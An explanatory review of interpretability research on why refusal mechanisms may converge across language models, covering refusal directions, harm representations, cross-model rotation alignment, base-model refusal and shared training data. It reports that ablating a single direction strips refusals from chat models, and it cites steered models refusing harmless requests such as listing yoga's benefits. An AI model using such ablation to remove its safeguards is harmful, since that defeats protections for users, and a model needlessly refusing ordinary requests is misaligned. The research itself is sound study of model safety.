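# Why refusal mechanisms might converge across independently trained language models

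## What a refusal mechanism is, and what it means for two models to share one

A chatbot refuses when it declines a request, usually because the request is harmful. The large language models behind chatbots learn to do this in training, where developers supply examples of requests to decline and suitable replies. A refusal mechanism is the process inside the network that leads from a harmful request to a reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Developers specify the behaviour, but the mechanism develops during training without anyone designing it.

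Researchers who study the internals of chat models from different companies keep finding that a small number of directions in a model's internal space separate the requests it refuses from those it answers. Changing the model along those directions changes how often it refuses. There are two broad explanations for this similarity. It may have a common cause, such as overlapping web text, reused safety datasets, outputs from the same older "teacher" model, or similar conversation formatting. Or the models may have converged, with separate training leading each to the same solution because the task, or learning in general, favours it. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing exactly what the models have in common, and "the same mechanism" can refer to several different claims.

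### How a chat model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to answer questions or decline them. The developer then turns the base model into an assistant through post-training, using instructions paired with good answers, human preferences between answers, and safety examples. Explicit training in refusal happens during post-training.

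The network is a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. For every token, the model carries a list of numbers called the activation, often several thousand entries long, and each layer adds adjustments to it. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is an arrow in that space. After the last layer, the activation at the prompt's final token determines the probabilities for the next token, which begins the reply.

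Chat models take input in a fixed format called the chat template. Marker tokens surround the user's message, and the last of them open the assistant's turn. These last markers are the same for every request, but their activations differ because the network can use everything earlier in the conversation to compute them. The marker just before the reply is the decision token, where the model determines whether to refuse.

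### The refusal direction

The standard way to look for a refusal mechanism is to compare averages. Take a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones, run the model on both, and record the activation $x(p)$ for each request $p$ at one layer and one token position. The refusal direction is the difference between the two means:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

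Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful requests give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The refusal direction is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, $r$ = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the arrow of length one that points the same way, $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

Having a direction that separates two groups does not show that the model uses it. For that, researchers intervene. Adding $r$ to the average harmless activation gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), exactly the harmful average, and if the direction matters the model should now refuse harmless requests. The opposite intervention is ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

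$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

For the harmful mean, $\hat r \cdot x$ is 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the harmless mean, $\hat r \cdot x$ is 2, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two means are now equal, so later parts of the network can no longer use the difference between them. Components at right angles to the direction are unchanged.

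This line of work began with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They examined thirteen openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns. For each model they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on other behaviour. They then measured refusal on 100 harmful instructions not used in the search. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates in every family. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and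 reasoning hardly changed.

Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

In each of thirteen models, a single direction in activation space was enough to turn refusal up or down. This regularity is striking, though a little less so because each direction was selected as the best of many candidates and will look cleaner than a typical one. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction. They also don't settle what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, but it might equally represent "harm" or "danger", and their finding of a similar signal in base models leaves that possibility open.

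### What the single direction left out

Later work has kept the finding that refusal has a simple handle and revised nearly everything else about it.

Averaging gives only one direction per layer and position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by starting from a random vector and adjusting it step by step until adding it raised refusal, removing it lowered refusal, and harmless answers stayed the same. They then extended the search to cones. A cone is the set of all combinations $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n$ of perpendicular directions $b_i$ with no negative weights. They required every direction in the cone to control refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, they found such cones with up to five dimensions. The effect became less reliable as dimensions were added, but it held up better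 in larger models, perhaps because a wider activation space has more room for separate directions.

The directions in a cone could still belong to one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that ablating one direction early in the network can weaken the expression of a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, and in a small Gemma model ablating more of them together had a larger effect than ablating one. However, all the searches aimed at the same target replies, which the researchers had generated with the old averaged direction, so the method may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of refusal. An averaged direction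 may be just one of the directions in a cone, so two models whose averaged directions differ could still have matching cones.

In a further revision, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's harm representation, its internal signal that a request is harmful, is distinct from its later decision to refuse. Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the two signals usually occur together. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues examined the mistakes, harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for accepted harmful requests lay close to those for other harmful requests, so activations there were grouped by harm. At the last token of the template, the activations for the same requests lay close to those for accepted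 harmless ones, so activations there were grouped by what the model was about to do.

Each position yields its own direction, and the two are quite different. Researchers usually compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harm direction and the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides.

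Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues distinguished them by asking the model whether a given request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model answers "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

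A reader of Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post about the work objected that "No" is a straight answer to the question, not a refusal, so perhaps the refusal direction does little more than promote words that sound like refusing. The reply was a partial concession that the name is functional and that the effect may be shallower than a real decision to decline. There is some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B with the direction removed could still recite a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so removing the direction does not simply delete the vocabulary.

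The separation of harm from refusal has held up well enough that *HARC* (2026) builds on it with a training method that ties the two directions together. Harm also looks less uniform than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* found that the subcategories of harm in the open model Olmo 3 7B share a structured region of the space but not a single direction.

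Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request lacks necessary information, exceeds the model's abilities, or treats the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected eleven kinds of refusal, including these and refusals of hate speech and help with crimes, and found a different direction for each. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had cosines of about 0.95 or more.

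When Joad and colleagues added each of these eleven directions to Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, usually to above 90% for both. Some of this similarity is to be expected, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses everything, but the same trade-off appeared at weaker strengths. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which led Llama to refuse only 65% of harmful requests and Qwen only 50%. The wording of the refusals differed more. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that all cited the limits of an AI, while in Llama and Qwen the same kind of direction more often produced ordinary safety refusals.

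The ablation results were less tidy. In Gemma, ablating a direction computed from a single kind of refusal overturned at most about 14% of the refusals in a mixed test set, whereas ablating one computed from all eleven kinds overturned 81%. Joad and colleagues explain both the steering and ablation results using sparse autoencoders, tools that break an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. A small core of features recurs across all eleven kinds of refusal, and many other features are specific to particular topics or styles. Pushing on any of the directions therefore affects the core, but removing one leaves many of the other features in place. The evidence covers only three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared with the original thirteen models, but it fits the cones well, and refusal is better described as one control with many parts than as one direction.

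### Comparing directions between two models

All the cosines so far compare arrows within a single model. Cosines between arrows from different models are almost useless, and the two-dimensional example shows why.

Suppose model B is a copy of model A with its activation space rotated by 90 degrees, so that the point $(a, b)$ in A becomes $(-b, a)$ in B. Every layer of B is rotated to match, so the two models give identical replies to every prompt. If A's refusal direction is (3, 4), then B's is (−4, 3), and the cosine between them is (3 × −4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0. Judged by cosine, the two models appear to have nothing in common, even though their refusal mechanism is the same. If the rotation were 180 degrees, the cosine would be −1 and they would appear to be opposites.

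Real models start training from different random weights, and very little in the training objective ties a given concept to a given coordinate. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts at 0.016 to 0.020 for models with widths of 2,560 to 4,096. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), refusal directions from models with separately trained bases had raw cosines between −0.019 and 0.032, about what chance would give. Using a direction from one model in another without alignment can also mislead. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), directions for sentiment and two other properties were taken from one training run of the small model Pythia-70m and added unchanged to other runs, where they disturbed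 the outputs more than they did in the original run.

The remedy is to undo the turn before comparing. Researchers send the same prompts through both models, centre each cloud of activations on its own mean, and collect the results in two matrices $A$ and $B$ with one column per prompt. They then look for the rotation $R$ that brings the first cloud as close as possible to the second:

$$\min_R \; \lVert RA - B \rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

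The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the constraint restricts $R$ to rotations, with or without a reflection. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its exact solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $BA^\top$. The relevant comparison is then between $R\,r_A$ and $r_B$. In the toy example, $R$ is the 90-degree rotation, so $R\,r_A$ is (−4, 3) and its cosine with $r_B$ is 1.

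A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so it can't create structure that wasn't already there. A more flexible map would fit more closely, but it could create a resemblance by stretching some directions and shrinking others. A rotation is often enough. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately, each on a single language, and tested whether a sentence's activation in one model could pick out its translation in another. This succeeded 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after one rotation. More flexible maps had lower fitting error but retrieved fewer correct matches.

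This method can mislead in two ways. When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, the data determine the rotation only along the directions the prompts span, as *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) shows for rotations between languages inside one model. A rotation fitted on prompts unrelated to harm may therefore reveal little about refusal. High-dimensional point clouds also fit each other to some extent by chance, so a similarity score needs to be compared with a baseline. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), language models of different families reached a similarity of 0.77 after rotation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, but deliberately mismatched word pairs reached 0.40.

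A model's coordinates are not completely arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measured how well the individual axes of different models correspond and found that randomly rotating one model's axes made the correspondence worse. The rotation would have made no difference if the axes had no shared meaning. Models therefore share some of that meaning, but far too little to make the raw cosine between two models' refusal directions a meaningful comparison.

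### Five levels of similarity

Two models can share a refusal mechanism in at least five senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- Form: in both models a few directions control refusal. Arditi and colleagues' thirteen models are alike in this sense, whichever way their arrows point.
- Geometry: the directions match after a rotation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a refusal direction from one model, once rotated into another's space, does affect refusal there. The size of the effect does not track how closely the rotated arrow lines up with the receiving model's own candidates, so this is evidence that a direction can be carried across, and weaker evidence that both models have the same one.
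- Input: the decision depends on the same information. A model may refuse because its harm representation is active or because of something cruder, such as alarming vocabulary in an innocent question. The harmless requests that Zhao and colleagues' models refused are a case of this kind, since the activations at the end of the request grouped them with harmless ones.
- Timing: both models fix the decision at a similar depth. The most effective direction in Arditi and colleagues' study came from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B and from more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. This is a rough indicator, because they chose the layer by the strength of the intervention and not by watching the decision form.
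- Behaviour: both models refuse the same prompts. Models can fail here even when they share a training recipe, as the different jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal) that work on identically trained models show.

In practice, models can be alike at one level and differ at another. *Skin-Deep* (2026) compared several model families on matched prompts, using a measure that depends only on how the prompts lie relative to one another and is therefore unaffected by rotation. Every pair of families arranged the prompts more similarly than in shuffled data. But the depth at which harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart differed between families, and for some pairs the profiles over depth even ran in opposite directions. An explanation for the shared arrangement, such as similar pretraining text, would still need to explain these differences in depth.

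## Shared pretraining text

The most obvious common cause is the text that base models learn from, most of which developers take from the same public web. To predict that text well, a model has to learn what people treat as dangerous, illegal or shameful, because news reports, court records, forum arguments and novels all depend on it. Two companies that never exchange data would therefore begin post-training with models that have much the same notion of harm. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the web has also carried chatbot output, including refusals in the familiar apologetic style. On this view, post-training mainly links a notion of harm that every base model has to a kind of reply that every recent base model can already produce.

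If shared pretraining text explains the convergence, base models should refuse some harmful requests before any safety training, and those trained on more recent text should refuse in ways that more closely resemble chatbots. The internal signals behind refusal should already exist in the base model and remain after post-training, and changing the pretraining text should change refusal behavior.

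### How much text models share

Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages published in regular snapshots, supplies most of the text in the large open corpora. According to *Dolma* (2024), the Falcon models' corpus and the 30-trillion-token second version of RedPajama come entirely from it. Dolma, the corpus made for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, has about three trillion tokens, of which 2.18 trillion come from Common Crawl pages, according to *OLMo* (2024).

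Some corpora overlap by design. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt to rebuild the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model from the same seven sources, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia, GitHub and C4, an earlier cleaned-up crawl. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of RedPajama's unique documents come from C4. Other corpora overlap even though separate teams built them. The multilingual corpora FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 use different filters, but *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that their Turkish portions alone share 13.3 million documents, or 9.19 billion tokens.

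Datasets drawn from the same source don't necessarily share many documents, though. The English part of mC4 draws on a superset of the crawls behind C4 and is about ten times larger, so if it contained all of C4, those documents would make up roughly a tenth of it. *What's In My Big Data?* found that they make up 0.04%. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, contains less than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's thousand largest domains. Training a chat model only on such a corpus and then giving it ordinary post-training would be a good test of the shared-text view.

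These figures describe open corpora, and most companies do not publish theirs. Document overlap may also be the wrong measure. Two samples of the web with no pages in common would still both contain thousands of accounts of poisonings and frauds, told with similar disapproval. This makes the shared-text view more plausible but harder to refute, since nearly any two corpora share text in this loose sense.

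Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text was near zero before 2022 and about 24% in August 2026. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Those rates imply a share of roughly 2% in early 2023 and 11% at the start of 2025. Llama 3, the newest model family in Arditi and colleagues' study, came out in April 2024, so all thirteen of the study's models were trained on a web with far less AI-generated text than today's.

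The 24% covers all AI text, and refusals are presumably a tiny part of it. About four-fifths of the growth came from the least-linked domains, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. AI text on a roofing contractor's site, for example, is more likely to be advertising copy than a refusal. Developers' quality filters may also discard many of these pages. The spread of chatbot text means base models could learn assistant-style refusals from the web, but it doesn't show how many refusals they saw.

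### Base models that already refuse

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although developers long assumed that refusal begins in post-training, and Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse such requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat models built on them. They formatted each request as a user's message with an assistant's reply to follow, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

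Kissane and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model. Adding either direction to a base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals, much as it does in chat models. They concluded that, in these two families, post-training strengthens a mechanism the model already learned in pretraining.

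LLaMA 1 serves as a control because its web text predates November 2022 and so can't contain ChatGPT's refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, the chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. Adding LLaMA 1's own refusal direction to it often produced an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. Ablation did not remove the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, ablating the chat model's direction removed refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not.

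This fits the shared-text view rather well. Models trained on older web text have a crude tendency to decline, while those trained on newer web text refuse more like a chatbot, which leaves post-training less to change. But the comparison rests on one older model, LLaMA 1, which is also less capable than the other two and sometimes just repeated the request. Kissane and colleagues accept that this alone could explain the difference.

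Comments under the post report a check on a second model with early data, Pythia 12B, whose training corpus is public. It refused 13% of the harmful requests. When given an opening line that described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of those refusals were of the incompetent kind. The result suggests that a base model's refusals depend heavily on the character whose lines it is predicting. One commenter noted that a base model would presumably predict less scrupulous behavior from a henchman than from an assistant. A model could also learn the wording of refusals without chatbot text, since people on forums often write that they are sorry and can't help.

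#### How pure is a base model?

The main objection in the comments was that some of these "base" models were not base models in the usual sense. Qwen's developers had stated that Qwen 2's pretraining data included synthetic text from earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". The commenters suspected the same of Qwen 1.5, whose data are undocumented. Gemma 2's developers had filtered its pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. One commenter suggested that removing compliant answers to harmful requests might leave mostly refusals, but later withdrew this as the main explanation because LLaMA 1 also refuses. Another reader replied, correctly, that a model trained to predict instruction data is still a next-token predictor, but the objection was about where the text came from. Kissane and colleagues added the objection to their list of limitations.

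If a base model refuses because its developer added instruction examples to the pretraining mix, the refusal comes from that developer's choice of data and not from the web text that all developers share. Any resemblance between different companies' models would then depend on whether the companies chose similar examples.

Later work has strengthened the objection. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested newer base models on 200 harmful requests without trying to bypass refusal. Qwen refused 97.5% of them, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. Overlapping web crawls cannot easily explain such a wide spread. The paper instead suggests data filtering and explicit safety examples during pretraining, which vary by developer.

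Pretraining on text about safety can make models less likely to produce harmful completions. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added passages of safety reflection to pretraining and tested the models before any fine-tuning. On prompts meant to draw out harmful completions, the ordinary base model failed 9.89% of the time, and the two models with added reflection failed 2.92% and 1.01% of the time.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, show how synthetic training text can affect a base model's answers. They studied Olmo 3 7B, whose base training includes synthetic reasoning traces in a mid-training stage after the main pretraining. The word "Okay" opens 83% of these traces, and making the base model begin its answer with a paragraph break and "Okay" raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%. To check that the data caused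 this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller mid-training mix and trained again. Accuracy on answers opening with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. The base model had learned to associate an opening word with a way of answering. Refusal works similarly in the same model. An apologetic opening made it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, and other openings led to more selective or more compliant answers, in patterns that match different types of training data. The base model's refusal behaviour is therefore a set of possible behaviours rather than a single one fixed by web text, and some of them come from text that developers wrote or generated on purpose.

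### Is the refusal direction there before post-training?

Refusal rates measure how base models behave. The shared-text view also requires that the internal signal come from pretraining, and the findings of two studies appear to conflict on whether it does.

Arditi and colleagues tested in an appendix whether the refusal direction already exists in base models. They took the direction from each of four chat models, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through that model and its base model, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the direction. In the base models, as in the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the direction does exist in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

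Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Olmo 3 7B, for which the Allen Institute has published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from throughout training. The study tracked a moral subspace and the refusal direction across those checkpoints. The moral subspace is spanned by three directions that separate morally loaded from neutral text, each from a different dataset of stories, fables or everyday judgments. At training step 1,000, the subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining, and this rose to 0.999. For refusal, Reblitz-Richardson extracted a precursor direction from the base model, using the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests as in the chat model. The precursor and the chat model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 at the same layer.

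The precursor's cosine with the later refusal direction is low but above chance. Random directions would give about 0.012, ignoring sign. Because activations are spread unevenly through the space, Reblitz-Richardson also drew random directions with the same uneven spread, and 95% of those gave values below 0.070. The precursor's cosine is about twice that. Noise can't explain the low value, since directions from different halves of the prompt set agreed almost perfectly (0.99). The precursor also doesn't gradually turn into the refusal direction. Over thirteen checkpoints late in pretraining, it settled into its own final form while its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

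Setting 0.999 against 0.155 exaggerates the difference between the moral subspace and the refusal direction, because the first figure compares two stages of pretraining and the second compares a base model with a post-trained one. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, rotated the moral subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with its earlier form, and later stages left it there. On the fairer comparison of 0.757 with 0.155, post-training changes both but changes the refusal direction far more.

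#### Why the two results can both hold

Arditi and colleagues projected base-model activations onto the chat model's direction. Reblitz-Richardson extracted a direction from each model separately and compared the two. These are different measurements, and a little algebra shows how far apart their answers can be. Let $r_b$ be the direction extracted from the base model and $\hat r_c$ the chat model's, scaled to length one. The gap between the base model's average harmful and harmless prompts along the chat direction is

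$$\hat r_c \cdot r_b = \lVert r_b \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The gap is zero only if they are exactly perpendicular.

Suppose the chat direction is (0, 1) and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model is (6.4, 1). The cosine between them is about 0.15, close to the value in Olmo 3. In the base model, harmful prompts lie on average one unit further along the chat direction than harmless ones. If individual prompts vary by only 0.2 along that axis, the groups hardly overlap, and a plot of the projections will show the refusal direction separating them. Yet with a cosine of 0.155, only $0.155^2$, or about 2.4%, of the difference's squared length lies along the chat direction. Reblitz-Richardson also found that activations in the post-trained model vary very little along the refusal direction. If the same is true in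 the base model, a small gap there would be easy to see.

Overlap of this size is probably not the full explanation, because Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction is expressed about as strongly in base models as in chat models. If both measurements came from the same position and the cosine were 0.155, the base model's difference vector would have to be more than six times as long as the chat model's to produce equal gaps.

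The two studies measured at different positions, however. Arditi and colleagues took activations at a line break straight after the instruction, and Reblitz-Richardson took them at the decision token. That could matter, because Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal decision at the end of the template. Base and chat models may look alike at the line break because both represent harm there, and differ at the decision token because the base model has had little or no training in deciding whether to refuse. This explanation is an inference, and the studies also used different models. A direct test would apply both measurements at both positions in one pair of base and chat models.

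*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) comes closest to that test. Du, Li and colleagues extracted separate directions from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the final chat model. The base direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Without intervention, the chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1%, but ablating the base direction only reduced it to 95%. Adding the base direction made the chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, whereas adding its own direction made it refuse all of them. The base direction worked partly on the version with supervised fine-tuning only. Adding it made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests, but ablating it had no effect on refusals.

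Du and colleagues found the same general failure of transfer in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which come from the two families in which Kissane and colleagues had shown that the chat model's direction does control the base model. So base models already respond to the direction that chat models use, but the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests in a base model is not the one its chat model relies on. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and position for each model separately, which may have lowered their cosine similarities, but Reblitz-Richardson compared directions at a fixed layer and also got a low value.

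Du and colleagues extracted a truthfulness direction, which separates true from false statements, in the same way and found that it was highly similar before and after post-training. The base model's direction changed the chat model's answers about as effectively as the chat model's own did. Pretraining can evidently produce a direction that post-training leaves largely unchanged, but the refusal direction isn't one of these.

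### Changing the text and watching the result

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and ablating the direction extracted from it made almost no difference. Every later checkpoint refused nearly all the prompts. From supervised fine-tuning onward, the model had a working refusal direction closely aligned with that of the final model, although ablating it had a larger effect in the later checkpoints.

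This agrees with Reblitz-Richardson about when the mechanism appears, though the evidence from the base model is weaker than it looks. The base model hardly refuses, so ablation has almost no refusal to remove, and the lack of an effect doesn't show that the direction is missing. The result does show that ordinary pretraining doesn't always produce a base model that refuses. The model has only one billion parameters, which may be part of the reason.

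In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the pretraining text of OLMo 2 1B. They split a checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens into six branches and trained each on a further 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a single source: general web text, a differently filtered web corpus, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusal examples, and the same preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

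After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety branches differed by about one point on refusal, on following instructions and on general ability. Preference training, which was not aimed at safety, then reduced refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch.

The order of the text mattered as much as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the branch trained on safety text last lost 2.6 points of refusal, and the branch trained on it first lost 12.7. Exposure to refusals alone does not seem to explain the protection, because the text about norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced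 a similar gap, with losses of 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. The effect also had the same direction in Pythia 1B, although the branches of that model did not start at the same level of refusal.

These results give the shared-text view mixed support. Different text had a lasting effect that tests after supervised fine-tuning did not reveal. But those tests also show that identical fine-tuning was enough to make refusal rates match despite different text, so matching refusal rates in two finished chat models are poor evidence that they learned from similar text. This conclusion is limited because the branches shared their first 49 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues also measured only behaviour, so it is unknown whether the branches' refusal directions differed.

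The trace is smaller when the safety text makes up less of the total training. When the same 500 million tokens came after 504 billion tokens of earlier training, the safety branch's advantage fell to 3.0 points, and after about four trillion it was roughly 0.5. A small batch of safety text that happened to fall at the end of a large training run would therefore have little effect. But developers now use much larger late stages. The mid-training mix for Olmo 3, which its developers selected, has 100 billion tokens, 200 times as many as Lu and colleagues' final window.

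### Which similarities shared text can explain

Shared pretraining text best explains why refusal mechanisms would have similar inputs. Base models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before refusal training, and Olmo 3 has a stable moral subspace by the end of pretraining. If every base model has a harm representation, it is an obvious signal for post-training to link to refusal. Post-training can still use that signal differently in different models. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of four models suggests that refusal in Llama 3.1 draws on broad moral content, while refusal in Olmo 3 depends mainly on a narrower signal of harm.

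Shared pretraining text is a weaker explanation for similar geometry. It could well give two models harm representations that match after a rotation, but it doesn't explain matching refusal directions well, because in Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 the direction that controls refusal has only a faint counterpart in the base model. If refusal directions do match across models from different companies, it is probably because of post-training, or how post-training acts on representations that were already similar. Comparing repeated pretraining runs on identical text will test this more strictly.

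Pretraining on web text doesn't reliably produce refusal that a single direction controls. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 had such a direction, but their pretraining data are the most in doubt. LLaMA 1 refused without one, and OLMo 2 1B hardly refused until supervised fine-tuning.

The evidence has weakened the shared-text view most on behaviour. Shared text can explain why base models refuse at all, and chatbot text on the web may explain why newer ones sound like assistants when they refuse. But shared text can't explain why one base model refuses 97.5% of harmful requests and another 29.5%. None of these experiments measured the layer at which refusal is determined in base models from different companies, so they provide no evidence for or against shared text as an explanation of its timing.

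## Reused safety datasets and shared teacher models

The direction that controls refusal seems to form mostly in post-training, so the common cause may lie there too. Two developers may have trained on the same published safety examples, or on text from the same older model, called a teacher. These causes overlap in practice, because language models wrote most of the replies in the published datasets. Still, shared safety examples should lead models to wrongly refuse the same harmless requests, while a shared teacher should make them resemble it in any trait its text can convey, even if their developers chose entirely different prompts.

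### The public datasets and their users

Six public datasets recur in the documentation of open models. Three come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the developer of OLMo. UltraFeedback is a general dataset, not a safety dataset, but many developers use it in the same stage of training.

| Dataset | Contents | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | About 170,000 pairs of replies, ranked by crowd workers for helpfulness or harmlessness | Anthropic's own models |
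| BeaverTails (Peking University, 2023) | About 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, labelled for 14 kinds of harm | Alpaca 7B |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 64,000 general prompts with four replies each, scored by GPT-4 | 17 commercial and open models |
| WildJailbreak (Ai2, 2024) | 262,000 harmful and harmless prompts, direct or disguised, with replies | GPT-3.5 |
| WildGuardMix (Ai2, 2024) | 92,000 items labelled for harm and refusal | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna, OLMo and others |
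| CoCoNot (Ai2, 2024) | About 11,500 requests a model should not simply fulfil, including incomplete and unanswerable ones | GPT-4 |

These six datasets are not fully independent. Many of the questions in BeaverTails come from prompts that Anthropic's crowd workers wrote to provoke harmful replies. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han et al., 2024) describes adding prompts from HH-RLHF and Anthropic's red-teaming data to WildGuardMix, including subsets that were already in two other safety datasets, Aegis and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. Several organisations have therefore used the same few thousand Anthropic prompts in their safety data.

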